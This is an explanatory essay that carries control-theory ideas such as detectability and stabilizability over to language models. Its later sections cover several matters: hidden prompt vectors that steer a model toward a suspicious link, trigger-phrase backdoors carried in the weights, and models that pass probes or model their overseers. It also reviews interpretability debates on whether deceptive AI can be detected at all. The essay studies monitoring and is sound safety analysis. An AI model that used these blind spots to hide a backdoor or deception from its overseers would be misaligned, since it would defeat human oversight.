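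The hidden part of a machine is an autonomous system whenever the visible part is at rest and there are no inputs. To show from noiseless data that it dies away, the engineer has to identify its dynamics completely. Once the machine is running, detectability lets her operate it without sensors on the hidden part and without ever knowing what state that part is in. But it does little to reduce what she must learn about the hidden part to show that running the machine this way is safe.

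This conclusion depends on using data alone and on the property in question. Stabilizability can take less information to establish. In one of van Waarde and colleagues' examples, a system with two variables starts at (0, 0), an input of 1 moves it to (1, 0), and with no further input it moves to (0, 1). The engineer can infer that the input affects the first variable and that the first variable affects the second. That makes the system controllable, and hence stabilizable, although the data do not determine two of the four entries of A.

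Knowing that a stabilizing controller exists isn't always enough to find one. Suppose a single variable follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), and the only recording is a single step from x = 0, which contains no information about a. The system is stabilizable for every value of a. With the feedback u = K·x, however, K must lie between −2 and 0 if a = 1, and between 0 and 2 if a = −1. No single K works for both, and the recording is consistent with either value of a.

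Sometimes one controller works for every system that fits the data. Van Waarde and colleagues give an example with an unstable machine and only two recorded steps, too few to identify A and B. During those steps the inputs equaled −x₁ − 0.5·x₂, so the data show exactly how the machine behaves under that feedback, and it settles down. The engineer can adopt the rule without knowing how the machine would behave under any other. The two recorded states do cover both directions of the state space, and without that coverage no feedback of this kind would be guaranteed to work.

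### When the data leave the question open

A property may hold even if the data fail to establish it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis*, call data strongly informative for a property if every system that fits the data has it, and weakly informative if at least one does. Strong informativity is the notion used so far. If no system that fits the data has the property, the data rule it out.

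The same data can be enough to decide some properties of a system but not others. In one of their examples, with three state variables, every system that fits the data has a first variable that is multiplied by some unknown number a at each step. The input can't affect this variable, so the data show that the system is not controllable. The data also show that another eigenvalue is exactly 1, so the system is not stable. Whether it is stabilizable depends on whether a has magnitude below 1, and the data contain no information about a. The data are therefore weakly but not strongly informative for stabilizability.

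By the same definitions, the recording in which x₂ stays at zero is only weakly informative for detectability, because it fits a hidden factor of either 0.5 or 1.1. Similarly, an inspector who reports finding nothing inconsistent with a machine being safe has established only the weak property.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak informativity can still be useful. For controllability, they show that either none of the systems that fit the data are controllable or almost all are, meaning that the exceptions have volume zero. They consider this perhaps the most meaningful assessment available until there is more information.

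A hidden mode can't be assumed detectable just because almost all systems that fit the data are detectable. When x₂ is zero throughout the recording, the data determine neither the factor b by which x₂ multiplies itself nor the strength a with which it influences x₁. The system is undetectable only if a is exactly 0 and b has magnitude 1 or more, as in the version with factor 1.1. An a of exactly 0 is unlikely if values are chosen at random, but engineers often build machines so that certain parts don't influence each other.

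#### Knowledge that does not come from the data

Structural knowledge can replace missing data. Zhang and colleagues consider an inverted pendulum on a cart, with four state variables and three recorded steps. Three steps are too few to establish controllability from data alone. But the engineer knows, without measuring any masses or lengths, that the cart's velocity changes its position at a known rate and directly affects nothing else. This fixes one column of A, which together with the three steps is enough to prove that the system is controllable, but not to identify it.

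Such knowledge can also relax the requirement that data must identify A before they can establish stability. Suppose two variables obey

x₁(t+1) = 0.9·x₁(t) + c·x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.9·x₂(t)

and the engineer knows the second equation from physics. A recording with x₂ always zero then gives her the 0.9 in the first equation but not the coupling c. Both eigenvalues are 0.9 whatever c is, so she can conclude that the system is stable.

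However, the checking can become harder. Zhang and colleagues show that, for linear constraints in general, deciding whether the data establish controllability is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm handles all large cases efficiently. They know of no efficient deterministic algorithm for stability either.

#### Noise in the recording

Noise is a worse problem than missing knowledge if nobody can limit its size. Zhang and colleagues prove that if arbitrarily large noise can enter the state in even one direction, no recording can establish stability without prior knowledge, because noise could explain whatever the engineer saw in that direction.

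Here detectability does require less than full knowledge of the system. Eising and Trentelman give a two-variable example in which the first variable has a permanent sensor and is subject to unlimited noise. The recording does not determine three of the four entries of A, but it shows that the fourth, the coefficient of the second variable in its own update, is zero. That is enough for detectability, because if the second variable is hidden at all, it disappears after one step. The noise interferes only with what the engineer learns about the measured variable. If such noise affected x₂ in the original two-state example instead, no recording could establish detectability.

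The problem is less severe when the noise is bounded. If the noise never exceeds 1 in magnitude and x₂ starts at 100, a next value of 50 puts the hidden factor between 0.49 and 0.51. In their 2023 overview, van Waarde and colleagues describe tests for data with bounded noise, including tests for stability. The engineer must have grounds for the bound and be able to push the hidden part hard enough for its motion to stand out from the noise.

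### Inputs chosen with knowledge of the hidden part

Unrecorded inputs can undo the guarantee that detectability provides, as in Darouach's one-variable example. The engineer then needs strong detectability for the whole state, which means that if the outputs stay at zero, the state goes to zero whatever the inputs are.

An equivalent condition, perhaps easier to picture, involves an adversary who sees the whole state and chooses the unrecorded inputs as a fixed linear function of it. The system is strongly detectable exactly when it remains detectable for every such function. In the two-state example with the safe factor 0.5, if an unrecorded input w is added to x₂ at each step, the adversary can set w = 0.6·x₂ and raise the factor to 1.1. The system then behaves like the dangerous version, although its output is unchanged.

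If w pushes x₁ instead, the system is strongly detectable. Any push on x₁ appears in the output at the next step, so the adversary can keep the output at zero only by doing nothing.

The rank test for strong detectability includes the inputs. For every λ of magnitude 1 or more, the matrix [A − λI, B; C, D] must have rank n + rank [B; D], where semicolons separate rows and D describes any direct effect of the inputs on the sensors. When w pushes x₂, the matrix has rank 2 instead of the required 3, so the test fails.

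Strong detectability also takes more data to establish. The noisy recording in Eising and Trentelman's example is enough to establish ordinary detectability but not strong detectability. The true system is strongly detectable, because the second variable affects the measured first variable. But noise on the first variable hides that effect, so the engineer can't rule out a system in which the effect is absent.

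For outputs that only approach zero, Darouach adds a further condition that goes back to Hautus. When the whole state must approach zero and the unknown inputs act only on the state, this condition amounts to requiring every independent unknown input to show up in the outputs' rate of change. This requires at least as many independent sensors as independent unknown inputs.

An engineer who can limit the size of the inputs may not need these details about the hidden part. For a hidden factor r between 0 and 1, the accumulated effect of disturbances is at most d/(1 − r). This gives the earlier bound of 2d when r is 0.5 and a bound of 100d when r is 0.99, so a mode with the larger factor can accumulate fifty times as much, although both are stable.

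### Growth before decay

Detectability concerns only the limit as time goes to infinity, so it doesn't restrict what a stable hidden part does over any finite period.

Suppose the two variables with the unknown coupling c both belong to the hidden part of a larger machine, and c is 10. Each has a factor of 0.9, so each would fade on its own, and the pair passes the rank tests. Starting from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the second variable shrinks by 10 per cent at every step, but each step also adds 10 times its current value to the first. After t steps x₁ equals 10·t·0.9^(t−1), which is 10 after one step, 18 after two, and peaks near 39 at steps 9 and 10. It doesn't fall back below 1, the size of the original disturbance, until step 63.

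Increasing the coupling c raises the peak without changing the eigenvalues. With c = 1,000, the peak would be about 3,900 and both eigenvalues would still be 0.9. The engineer could therefore prove stability without knowing c, but she needs c to work out how large the hidden part can get. A steady disturbance makes the problem worse. A constant push of size d on x₂ eventually raises x₂ to 10d and, with c = 10, raises x₁ to 1,000d.

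An unstable mode can therefore be benign over a short enough run, as the hidden quantity with factor 1.1 was, and stable modes can be harmful, as this pair is if the specified harm begins at 20. If the machine is only approximately linear, a temporary peak may also carry it to a region where the equations no longer hold, and the predicted decay may not happen.

A Lyapunov function can supply the missing bound. For this pair, V = |x₁| + 200·|x₂| shrinks by at least 5 per cent at every step. V starts at 200, so x₁ can never exceed 200, which is about five times its true peak. To construct V, the engineer had to know c, or at least an upper bound on its size.

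### Errors in the model

The separation principle assumed that the observer's copy of the machine was exact. Suppose instead that inputs affect the real machine m times as strongly as they affect the copy. The input then no longer cancels from the equation for the estimation error, which becomes

e(t+1) = (A − LC)·e(t) + (m − 1)·B·u(t).

The error now depends on the input, the input depends on the estimate, and the eigenvalues of the combined system are no longer those of the controller and the observer taken separately.

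How much this matters depends on the design. For the two-state example with K = (0.4, 0) and L = (1, 0), the combined system remains stable as long as m is between 0.6 and 3.1, which is a comfortable margin.

In the 1970s, there was some reason to hope that a controller working from partial measurements would tolerate errors in the model of the machine. When engineers could measure the whole state, they had a standard method for choosing the feedback gain K to minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and control effort. Controllers built this way are guaranteed to tolerate a factor-of-two error in the strength of the input. When measurements are partial and noisy, the corresponding method combines this K with an observer that is optimal for the assumed noise. The result is called an LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) regulator. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed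 that these regulators have no guaranteed margins for such errors.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one sensor. Its two parameters are the weight on deviations relative to control effort and the strength of the disturbances relative to the sensor noise. If both are 1, the optimal controller fails when the real input is 6 per cent stronger than the model assumes. If both are 10,000, it fails when the input is only about 0.01 per cent stronger. Increasing both parameters further can make this margin arbitrarily small.

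The system in Doyle's example is fully observable and controllable, so no part of it is hidden, and the controller stabilizes it when the model is exact. The result shows that stability and optimality in the model don't guarantee any particular tolerance for error, so an engineer has to work out the margin for each design. It doesn't show that every such controller is fragile, or that hidden modes cause fragility.

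The same caution applies to the hidden part. Modes multiplied by 0.5 and by 0.99 at each step both pass the test for detectability, but the first factor could double before the mode stopped fading, while the second could grow by only about 1 per cent. Strong couplings can reduce this margin further. The model for the pair with c = 10 gives x₁ no influence on x₂. If there is actually a slight influence, the second equation becomes x₂(t+1) = 0.9·x₂(t) + ε·x₁(t), and the eigenvalues are 0.9 plus and minus the square root of 10ε. At ε = 0.001 the larger eigenvalue reaches 1, and the hidden part no longer dies away. An engineer relying on its stability would therefore have to know that an influence she had assumed to be zero was in fact smaller than 0.001.

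## Whether the definitions carry over to language models

To apply the theorems to a system, researchers must first define its state, inputs, outputs and time step. The definitions are usually obvious for a machine, but several are reasonable for a language model, and whether the model counts as observable or stable depends on which ones researchers choose.

### The text as the state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It reads up to c of the most recent tokens, scores every possible next token, and adds one to the text. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) treats these c tokens as the state. At each step the oldest token drops out, the others move up one place, and the new one enters at the end. The system therefore has the familiar form x(t+1) = A·x(t) + b·u(t), where A shifts the tokens, b places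 the new token u(t) at the end, and all the complexity is in how the model chooses u(t).

Liu and colleagues prove that someone who reads the output knows the last t tokens of the state after t steps, and the entire state after c steps. The proof is short, because by then the window contains only tokens that the reader has seen. Someone who also saw the prompt knows the state from the beginning. The paper's claim that current transformers (the usual architecture for language models) are observable means only this, and Liu and colleagues call the result relatively benign.

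Stability is just as easy to establish. With no new input, A empties the window within c steps, so all its eigenvalues are zero and the system would pass the Hautus test for detectability even without sensors. But a model that is writing keeps adding its own output to the window, and any harm would come from that output.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model without hidden prompts can't serve as a Trojan horse. This is true only of Trojan horses hidden in the prompt, the kind they study. If somebody has trained a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, the misbehaviour is in the weights, and a user can read every token of the state and still have no warning.

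The result also depends on the model feeding tokens back to itself. Liu and colleagues prove that some models that feed back unrestricted vectors of numbers instead of tokens are not observable. They do this by constructing one whose output is the same for every starting text. The proof doesn't show how common such models would be among those that people train.

### Hidden prompts

Companies that offer language models often precede the user's text with instructions the user can't see. To study this, Liu and colleagues add a hidden slot to the state and consider four types of model, which differ in what the slot holds. In the first type, the slot holds a fixed token. In the second, it holds a fixed vector that need not correspond to any token. In the third, it holds a blend of the m most likely next tokens, replaced at every step, so it works as a short memory. In the fourth, it holds a running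 average of all such blends, in which the weight of each earlier blend halves at every step.

The preprint of this work, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024), reports how often the hidden content makes no difference to the text. For the first type, the experimenters used sentences from film reviews as user prompts, tried 100 different hidden tokens and let the model write up to 100 tokens, choosing the highest-scoring token at each step. They looked for the largest group of hidden contents that produced identical text. For the memory models, they fixed the initial content and varied m from 1 to 20.

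| Hidden content | Largest indistinguishable group, GPT-2 | Largest indistinguishable group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| Fixed vector | 70% | 15% |
| Blend replaced at every step | about 80% | about 30% |

The model with the running average was not observable either. These measurements are old, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA-2 from 2023, and a hidden slot the size of one token is a poor stand-in for the long instructions that companies use today. A large group of hidden tokens that lead to the same text is not necessarily a problem, since two tokens most likely do so because neither matters much.

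The group shrinks if the user asks the right question. Liu and colleagues optimized a user prompt for GPT-2 to bring out differences between 1,000 possible hidden tokens, and the largest group fell to about 1 per cent. This could not have happened in a linear system, where the choice of a known input doesn't affect what can be inferred about the state from the outputs. In a language model, asking a different question may make a hidden state easy to identify.

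They also searched for a hidden vector that would leave the text unchanged up to a chosen point and then alter it. In one example, LLaMA-2-7B is asked whether large language models are dangerous. It begins with an identical definition of a language model with or without the malicious vector, but the vector makes it then direct the reader to a suspicious link. Finding such vectors took less than ten minutes on consumer graphics cards.

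The malicious vector never changes, so its hidden factor, as defined in the earlier sections, is exactly 1. In a linear system with n state variables, a difference in state that doesn't affect the first n outputs will never affect any later ones. The corresponding guarantee has no practical use for a language model. If the hidden content consists of tokens, the number of possible states is finite, so a limit exists, but with 50,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens it is around 10^4,700 steps.

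### Steering and its measurement

An engineer controls the inputs to a factory, but a language model takes input from anyone who writes a prompt or a web page that it reads. If a model were controllable through prompts, meaning that prompts could drive it to every possible state, an attacker could drive it to the harmful ones. A developer wants something closer to stabilizability by means that other people don't have.

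*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a dialogue as a control system. The user's messages are the inputs, the model's replies are the states, and the output is a measured attribute of a reply, such as its length. The system is controllable on a set of output values if, for every starting prompt and every value in the set, some sequence of messages can produce that value. Cheng and colleagues estimate controllability by sampling and find that current models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks".

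Their guarantee requires no knowledge of the model. If the attribute has N possible values, an experimenter who wants to see every value that occurs with probability p or more, with confidence 1 − δ, must sample at least log(δ/N)/log(1 − p) dialogues, and never fewer than N. With ten values and both p and δ set to 0.05, that is 104 dialogues. The guarantee doesn't cover values rarer than p. This is reasonable for someone checking whether she can get replies of a given length, but a dangerous reply may be rarer than that. For a reply that occurs once in a billion dialogues, the same formula gives 5.3 billion dialogues.

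*GenCtrl* deals only with outputs. Mamba models, which some researchers use as an alternative to transformers, are easier to analyze internally because their layers resemble the linear systems of the earlier sections. Each layer has a memory h that follows h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t), with output y(t) = C·h(t), but the matrices change with every token. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) computes an Influence Score for each token by adding up the strength of its effects on the outputs at its own position and all later ones. In three Mamba models, the average score rises with model size and training data quality. The last third of the layers has scores 6 to 11 times those of the first third.

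Some of the findings are hard to rely on because the abstract and the results section disagree. According to the abstract, recent tokens have the most influence, but in the results section early tokens have more. The abstract also has only one of the three models ranking content words above function words, while in the results section all three favour content words.

The score isn't a test of controllability. Like any measure of the effect of inputs on outputs, it misses hidden modes. In the two-state example, it would add up the terms C·Aᵏ·B = 1.2ᵏ, whatever the hidden factor was. The score also holds the matrices fixed at the values that the actual text produced, so it leaves out any effect a token has by changing them.

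Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about such models in their survey, *When control meets large language models*. They say that analysing controllability, observability and stability inside the models can ensure "bounded, reliable outputs". They describe Mamba variants with controllability or observability built into the matrices, and one that enforces stability by replacing any zero or positive diagonal entry of A with −0.00001.

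The memory does stay bounded, at least for one layer with a diagonal matrix and bounded inputs. This does not establish reliability, because an eigenvalue describes how long the memory lasts, not what it contains. With an entry of −0.00001, the memory takes about 69,000 units of time to halve, so a layer that is stable in this sense could retain a harmful instruction through a long conversation. According to the survey, prompting has no stability guarantee, and controllers that adjust activations rely on local linear approximations, which leaves safety over long horizons unresolved.

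### Recording a state and reading it

A model's developer can read every weight and activation, as Liu and colleagues also point out in the 2025 paper, so she is not limited to the view assumed so far. In control theory terms, C is the identity matrix, so there is no unobservable subspace and detectability holds automatically.

An engineer who wants to estimate a quantity z = F·x knows F. The developer still has no equivalent of F, because nobody has a formula for computing from a model's activations whether it is deceiving its user.

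*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) clearly illustrates the gap between recording and reading. It proves that in a standard transformer, different prompts almost certainly lead to different activations at the last token. The proof treats the activations as a smooth function of the weights. For any two different prompts, the weights that would make the activations coincide form a set of volume zero. Random initialization has probability zero of landing in this set, and gradient-descent training doesn't move the weights into it. In billions of comparisons on six language models, no two different prompts produced the same activations.

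Nikolaou and colleagues also recover the prompt from the activations. Their algorithm works one token at a time, trying candidates for the next token until the resulting activations match the recorded ones. It needs the activations at every position of some layer. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem for a matrix of last-layer activations and also treats the difficulty as computational, since the correct answer is unique.

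This is about as strong an observability result as one could want, because the network preserves every difference between prompts. But the developer already has the prompt, so being able to determine it from the network's states provides no new information. The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so it can't depend on what the network does with its input. Formal observability therefore falls far short of interpretability. Besides a difference between states, a probe needs a simple rule that separates dangerous states from harmless ones on texts its builder has never tried.

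The comparison with sensors makes more sense if the probe takes the role of the sensor. The hidden part then consists of whatever no probe reads, and it is hidden in a milder way than x₂ was, because the developer can build a new probe later and run it on activations she has stored. Her recordings still cover only the inputs that somebody has run. A linear system is completely known once the engineer has recorded one step from each of n independent states. A network's behaviour on a new input need not follow from its behaviour on any number of old ones. The weights determine what it will do, but the developer has to think of the input before she can find out. (A user or outside auditor who gets only the text is worse off, and closer to the engineer's original position.)

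### What "stable" could mean for a network

Detectability requires the hidden part to be stable, and there are at least four things that this might mean for an unexamined part of a network:

- The effect of a disturbance in that part fades over later tokens.
- A disposition that the part produces fades over further training.
- The part never influences harmful outputs.
- Its influence on harm stays below some bound.

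Two imaginary cases help to compare them. In the first, a model behaves well until a certain phrase appears, then does something harmful. In the second, an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out long tasks) writes notes to a file in one session and reads them in another.

The most literal translation requires disturbances to fade over successive tokens, and it fails for both the model with the trigger and the agent. The model's disposition is in its weights, which correspond to the equations rather than the state, and takes effect as soon as the phrase arrives, so nothing has to persist from one token to the next. An experimenter could disturb the activations on ordinary text, watch every disturbance die out, and learn nothing about the trigger. For the agent, the result depends on what the experimenter counts as part of the state. If the state is only the current window of text, any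 disturbance is gone when the session ends, but if it includes the file, a disturbance may last as long as the file does.

Fading isn't even a sign of good behaviour. A user who gives her name at the start of a conversation wants the model to retain it. And since the model's output becomes part of its input, changing one early word can change all the later text, usually harmlessly.

The second meaning takes training steps as the unit of time and the weights as the state. A step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, the measure of error on the training examples. If the trigger phrase never occurs in those examples, a direction in the weights that matters only after the phrase has no effect on the loss, so its factor is exactly 1. This is the same situation as the mass whose location no sensor measured. Many training methods also shrink all weights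 slightly at every step, but if they shrink them by one part in a million, 100,000 steps remove less than 10 per cent. In real models, the weights behind the disposition usually affect other behaviour too, so ordinary training may disturb it by accident. Finding out whether it does requires experiments with planted triggers. The agent's notes are not part of the weights, so further training doesn't change them.

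Requiring that the part never influence harmful outputs gives the right answer in both cases, provided that "never" covers all the relevant inputs and sessions. The part that responds to the trigger phrase influences harmful outputs on some inputs, and so does whatever part writes a note that later causes harm. But almost every other part fails this requirement too. A harmful message has to be grammatical to be of much use, so the parts responsible for grammar also influence it.

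A bound on influence is less absolute, but it needs to cover harm itself, over the specified inputs and the entire period. The argument about AI also depends on this definition of "benign". Limiting how far a part can move the activations isn't enough, because when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can turn a refusal into agreement. Limiting harm per session isn't enough for the agent, because its notes don't decay, and the earlier bound on accumulated disturbances, d/(1 − r), gives no limit when the hidden factor r is 1.

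Of the four conditions, the one requiring that a part never influence harmful outputs is closest to functional detectability, with harm as the chosen quantity z. It only needs rewording so that it doesn't rule out grammar. For nonlinear systems, control theorists compare pairs of histories with matching measurements, and the same method works here. If two runs have the same probe readings, they must also agree in harm, or any difference in harm must fade. Grammar passes this test if the probes detect whatever makes the harmful message harmful. A trigger that no probe detects fails, because two runs can have identical readings and differ in harm.

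The measurements in this test have to be only the probe readings. If they included the complete text, every deterministic model would pass, because the text and the weights together determine everything the model does. A developer would then know that some function of her data predicts harm, but not which one.

### Why separate checks do not add up

In a linear system, the response to two disturbances together is the sum of the responses to each. This property, superposition, is what allows an engineer to examine one mode at a time, since modes that fade separately also fade in combination. (Interpretability researchers use the same word for something different, the way a network packs more features into its activations than it has activations.)

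In a neural network, unlike a linear system, the combined effect of two features can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Take a unit that computes a + b − 1.5 and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a and b can each be 0 or 1, neither has any effect alone, but together they produce 0.5. Testing them separately would suggest that neither matters. Testing combinations soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 features have about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

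Approximating the network by a linear system doesn't remove the problem, because the approximation changes with the text. For example, a memory could hold two numbers that are updated by two kinds of token. The first kind doubles the second number, moves it to the first place and erases the rest. The second kind doubles the first number, moves it to the second place and erases the rest. Repeating either kind empties the memory in two steps, and both matrices have only zero eigenvalues. But when the two kinds alternate, the surviving number doubles at every step. Mamba's diagonal matrices prevent this within a layer, because no token can move a number from one place to another, but they don't prevent it in the loop through the other layers and the text.

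### A system that models its overseers

A hidden mode in a machine behaves the same way whatever sensors the engineer installs, because the state equation contains A and B but not C. This may not hold for a model that has information about how people monitor it. Its training text may describe probes and safety tests, and a test may look different from ordinary use. If the model's computations use this information, its behaviour depends on C, and a new probe may change what it was built to measure.

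A harmful model can pass a probe without intending to evade it. Suppose developers train many versions of a model and keep those with reassuring probe readings. This selects for any internal arrangement that produces such readings, including arrangements that leave the harm in place.

The closest counterpart in control theory is the adversary from the discussion of strong detectability, who could make a harmless hidden mode grow without changing any reading. If an unexamined part of a model can act this way, the developer has to show that no behaviour compatible with normal readings leads to harm. This is a much stronger claim than that the part would be harmless if left alone.

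The comparison probably overstates the danger in some respects. An unknown input comes from outside the equations, whereas the model's computation follows from weights the developer has and is unknown only because she has not interpreted it. The adversary also has complete information and always picks the worst input, while a model is limited by the information it has and what it can compute. How far a real model falls short of the adversary depends partly on the developer. If she builds a probe after training, and the probe neither influenced the choice of model nor appeared in its training text, then the model could not have adapted to it, and the probe is much more like a thermometer.

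## The case for targeted detection and the case for fuller understanding

A developer who builds a probe still has to decide what to look for and how far to trust the parts of the network the probe doesn't read. Interpretability researchers have argued about this for several years, mostly in essays and blog posts. Those discussed below ask how much of a network people need to understand, though none of them uses the terms detectability or stabilizability. Their question leads them to the same three premises: that safety needs only the dangerous states to be visible and correctable, that people can specify and recognise those states, and that what nobody examines is benign.

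### Checking every feature

One plan is for researchers to find every feature in a network and check each one for danger. This would leave nothing unexamined, so it wouldn't need the third premise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed this plan, and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the idea a year later.

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, starts from the kind of claim that safety requires, such as that a model will never lie. Machine learning researchers usually measure average behavior on typical inputs, but "never" also covers the worst case and inputs unlike any that people have tested. Researchers can't run a model on every possible input, but if they had a complete set of its features, they could check them one by one. Olah suggests that this might cover "all model behavior" in some sense.

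The set would be very large, and researchers would first have to disentangle the features that a network packs together. Olah hopes that features come in families. For example, some language models have neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language, and two variables, the token and the language, describe the whole family. This kind of structure could make a very large set of features manageable, as it can for a database with millions of entries.

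Olah objects to looking for dangerous states directly, without first understanding the network more fully, because people who start from a plausible guess about a network easily find false support for it. Suppose a vision model has a dog-head detector, and the layer just before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer will predict dog heads very accurately, even though the layer may have no dog-head detector. Similarly, a probe for deception could learn to respond to things that accompanied deception in its training examples, and it may then fail when deception occurs without them.

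Olah himself calls the enumeration plan a "vague, highly speculative idea". The plan also faces a difficulty discussed in the previous section, since features that are harmless separately can do harm in combination.

### What a list of features could leave out

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) challenges the assumptions behind the plan to enumerate a network's features. Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, though he was giving his own opinion. He agrees that researchers have found many features that correspond to directions in a network's activations, meaning weighted combinations of them. This supports the weak hypothesis that networks represent some or many of their features this way. The strong hypothesis is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. A list of features can completely describe a network only if the strong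 hypothesis is true and a person can understand the meaning of each direction in isolation.

Smith's main reason for doubt is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations before it moves, may prefer move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the better expected result. In a sense the program represents A as better, but the reason may not be stored anywhere an observer could read it. The choice of A must appear somewhere, but an observer learns that anyway when the program moves. Smith also mentions bacteria, which behave as though they were trying to maximise their reproductive success without representing that goal anywhere. If a model pursued a harmful goal this way, a complete list of its features might not include the goal.

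Even explicit variables can be hard to recognise. A variable that works like a loop counter in a program has a definite job but doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so a researcher who looked only at which texts activate it would probably not work out what it was. It is also unclear when a list of features is complete. Six features are enough to describe three colours and three shapes, but a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity may instead learn nine, one for each combination. With enough capacity, it could learn a separate feature for every example in its data, and that list would explain nothing.

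How much this matters depends on whether people want, in Smith's words, "existence proofs or exhaustive guarantees". Researchers learn something from finding a worrying feature even if only the weak hypothesis is true. But the strong hypothesis must also be true for them to conclude that the network is safe because they found no worrying features in the whole list.

Targeted detection does somewhat better than enumeration here, because a probe needs only some pattern in the activations that reliably accompanies deception, not a single feature for it. But tacit goals are a problem for the second premise too. If a goal exists only as an overall tendency across many separate behaviours, the model may never be in a particular "dangerous state" that a probe could detect.

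Smith shows that tacit representation is possible but leaves open how much of a language model works that way. He would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. A reader commenting on the essay noted that existing techniques can't distinguish a network without such features from one whose features no human can interpret. The two cases are about equally bad for someone trying to complete a safety check. Smith added that the strong hypothesis seems to predict that large enough autoencoders will settle on one true set of features, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models.

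### A scan for most problems

By 2025, Anthropic's chief executive described a less absolute aim. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" of models with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", including tendencies to deceive or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again to check the result. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

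Amodei's strongest reason for looking inside models is that deception makes outward tests unreliable. He compares such tests to asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist, which may be informative but is not reliable. He offers early evidence that looking inside can help, from an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Unlike a developer examining a new model, though, these teams knew there was a flaw to find.

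He acknowledges that the scan was still incomplete. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of Sonnet's concepts.

Amodei argues that none of this defeats the project, because interpretability is not all-or-nothing and every advance makes problems easier to diagnose. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't settle what a developer should conclude when a scan that finds most problems comes back clean, since the harm may lie in a problem the scan can't find.

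### Whether anyone can prove an absence

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he changed his mind. Writing in a personal capacity, he doubts that any current line of research, whether on a system's internals or its behaviour, will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor a superintelligent system. By "highly reliable" he means perhaps a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, though his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

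Nanda thinks people hold behavioural tests to a standard they forget to apply to interpretability. A deceptive model can fake its behaviour. But interpretability tools also miss things, nobody has a correct account of a network to check their results against, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

Nanda also asks how researchers could prove that a model has no mechanism for deception, since if they find none, they may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of the model, or 99, or 99.99. He gives no answer, and a percentage alone may not settle the question, just as one unstable hidden mode is enough to make a linear system undetectable, however many of its other modes can be observed.

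Nanda thinks a network has some clean, interpretable structure and a long, messy tail of special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but says he can't be sure. This guess is close to the third premise.

Nanda's practical advice is to combine many imperfect methods. A probe uses so little compute that it can run on everything a model does, and the cases it flags can go to a slower check that uses more. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". A second method adds more if it fails in different cases from the first. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases, together they miss 1 per cent when their failures are independent, but still 10 per cent when they always fail in the same cases. Independence is hardest to rely on with a model that is actively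 hiding something, because it may be hiding it from both checks.

He is more hopeful about powerful systems short of superintelligence, which he expects to be far easier to evaluate and control. He also sets aside the possibility that AI systems will do vast amounts of interpretability research themselves, because he feels unable to predict the results.

One reader of the post replied that safety might need much less evidence than Nanda supposed. The reader argued that any capable and nearly aligned model will understand that its developers want it to be aligned, so it will either help them or pretend to. Interpretability would then only have to show which of the two is happening, for instance by checking whether deception is high and rising from one model to the next or low and falling. This is a rare direct argument that partial understanding is enough, but it assumes that every relevant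 model either helps or pretends to. Another reader doubted that harm requires deceit or malice. A model might restrict people's freedom because it had concluded that this was good for them, and a probe for hostile intentions would not detect that.

### Running only the understood part

In the same discussion, a reader suggested a way to avoid having to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of the model, they could run their explanation instead of the model. This would leave out the other 0.1 per cent, along with any mechanism for deception in it, so they would no longer need the third premise.

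A developer can delete part of a network, but an engineer normally can't do the same with a physical system, because deleting x₂ from her equations doesn't remove it from the machine.

In the thread's replies, one person raised several difficulties. Existing explanations fall far short of 99.9 per cent, even for the small pieces of models they cover. An explanation may also bring back what researchers meant to leave out. If they replace the activations with a sum of labelled features, each feature still has a precise numerical strength, which could carry information its label doesn't mention, and some labels will be slightly wrong. Thousands of rules that each make sense may also add up to something nobody expected. Still, this person worried most about whether such a thorough explanation was achievable, and thought the idea plausibly helpful if it was.

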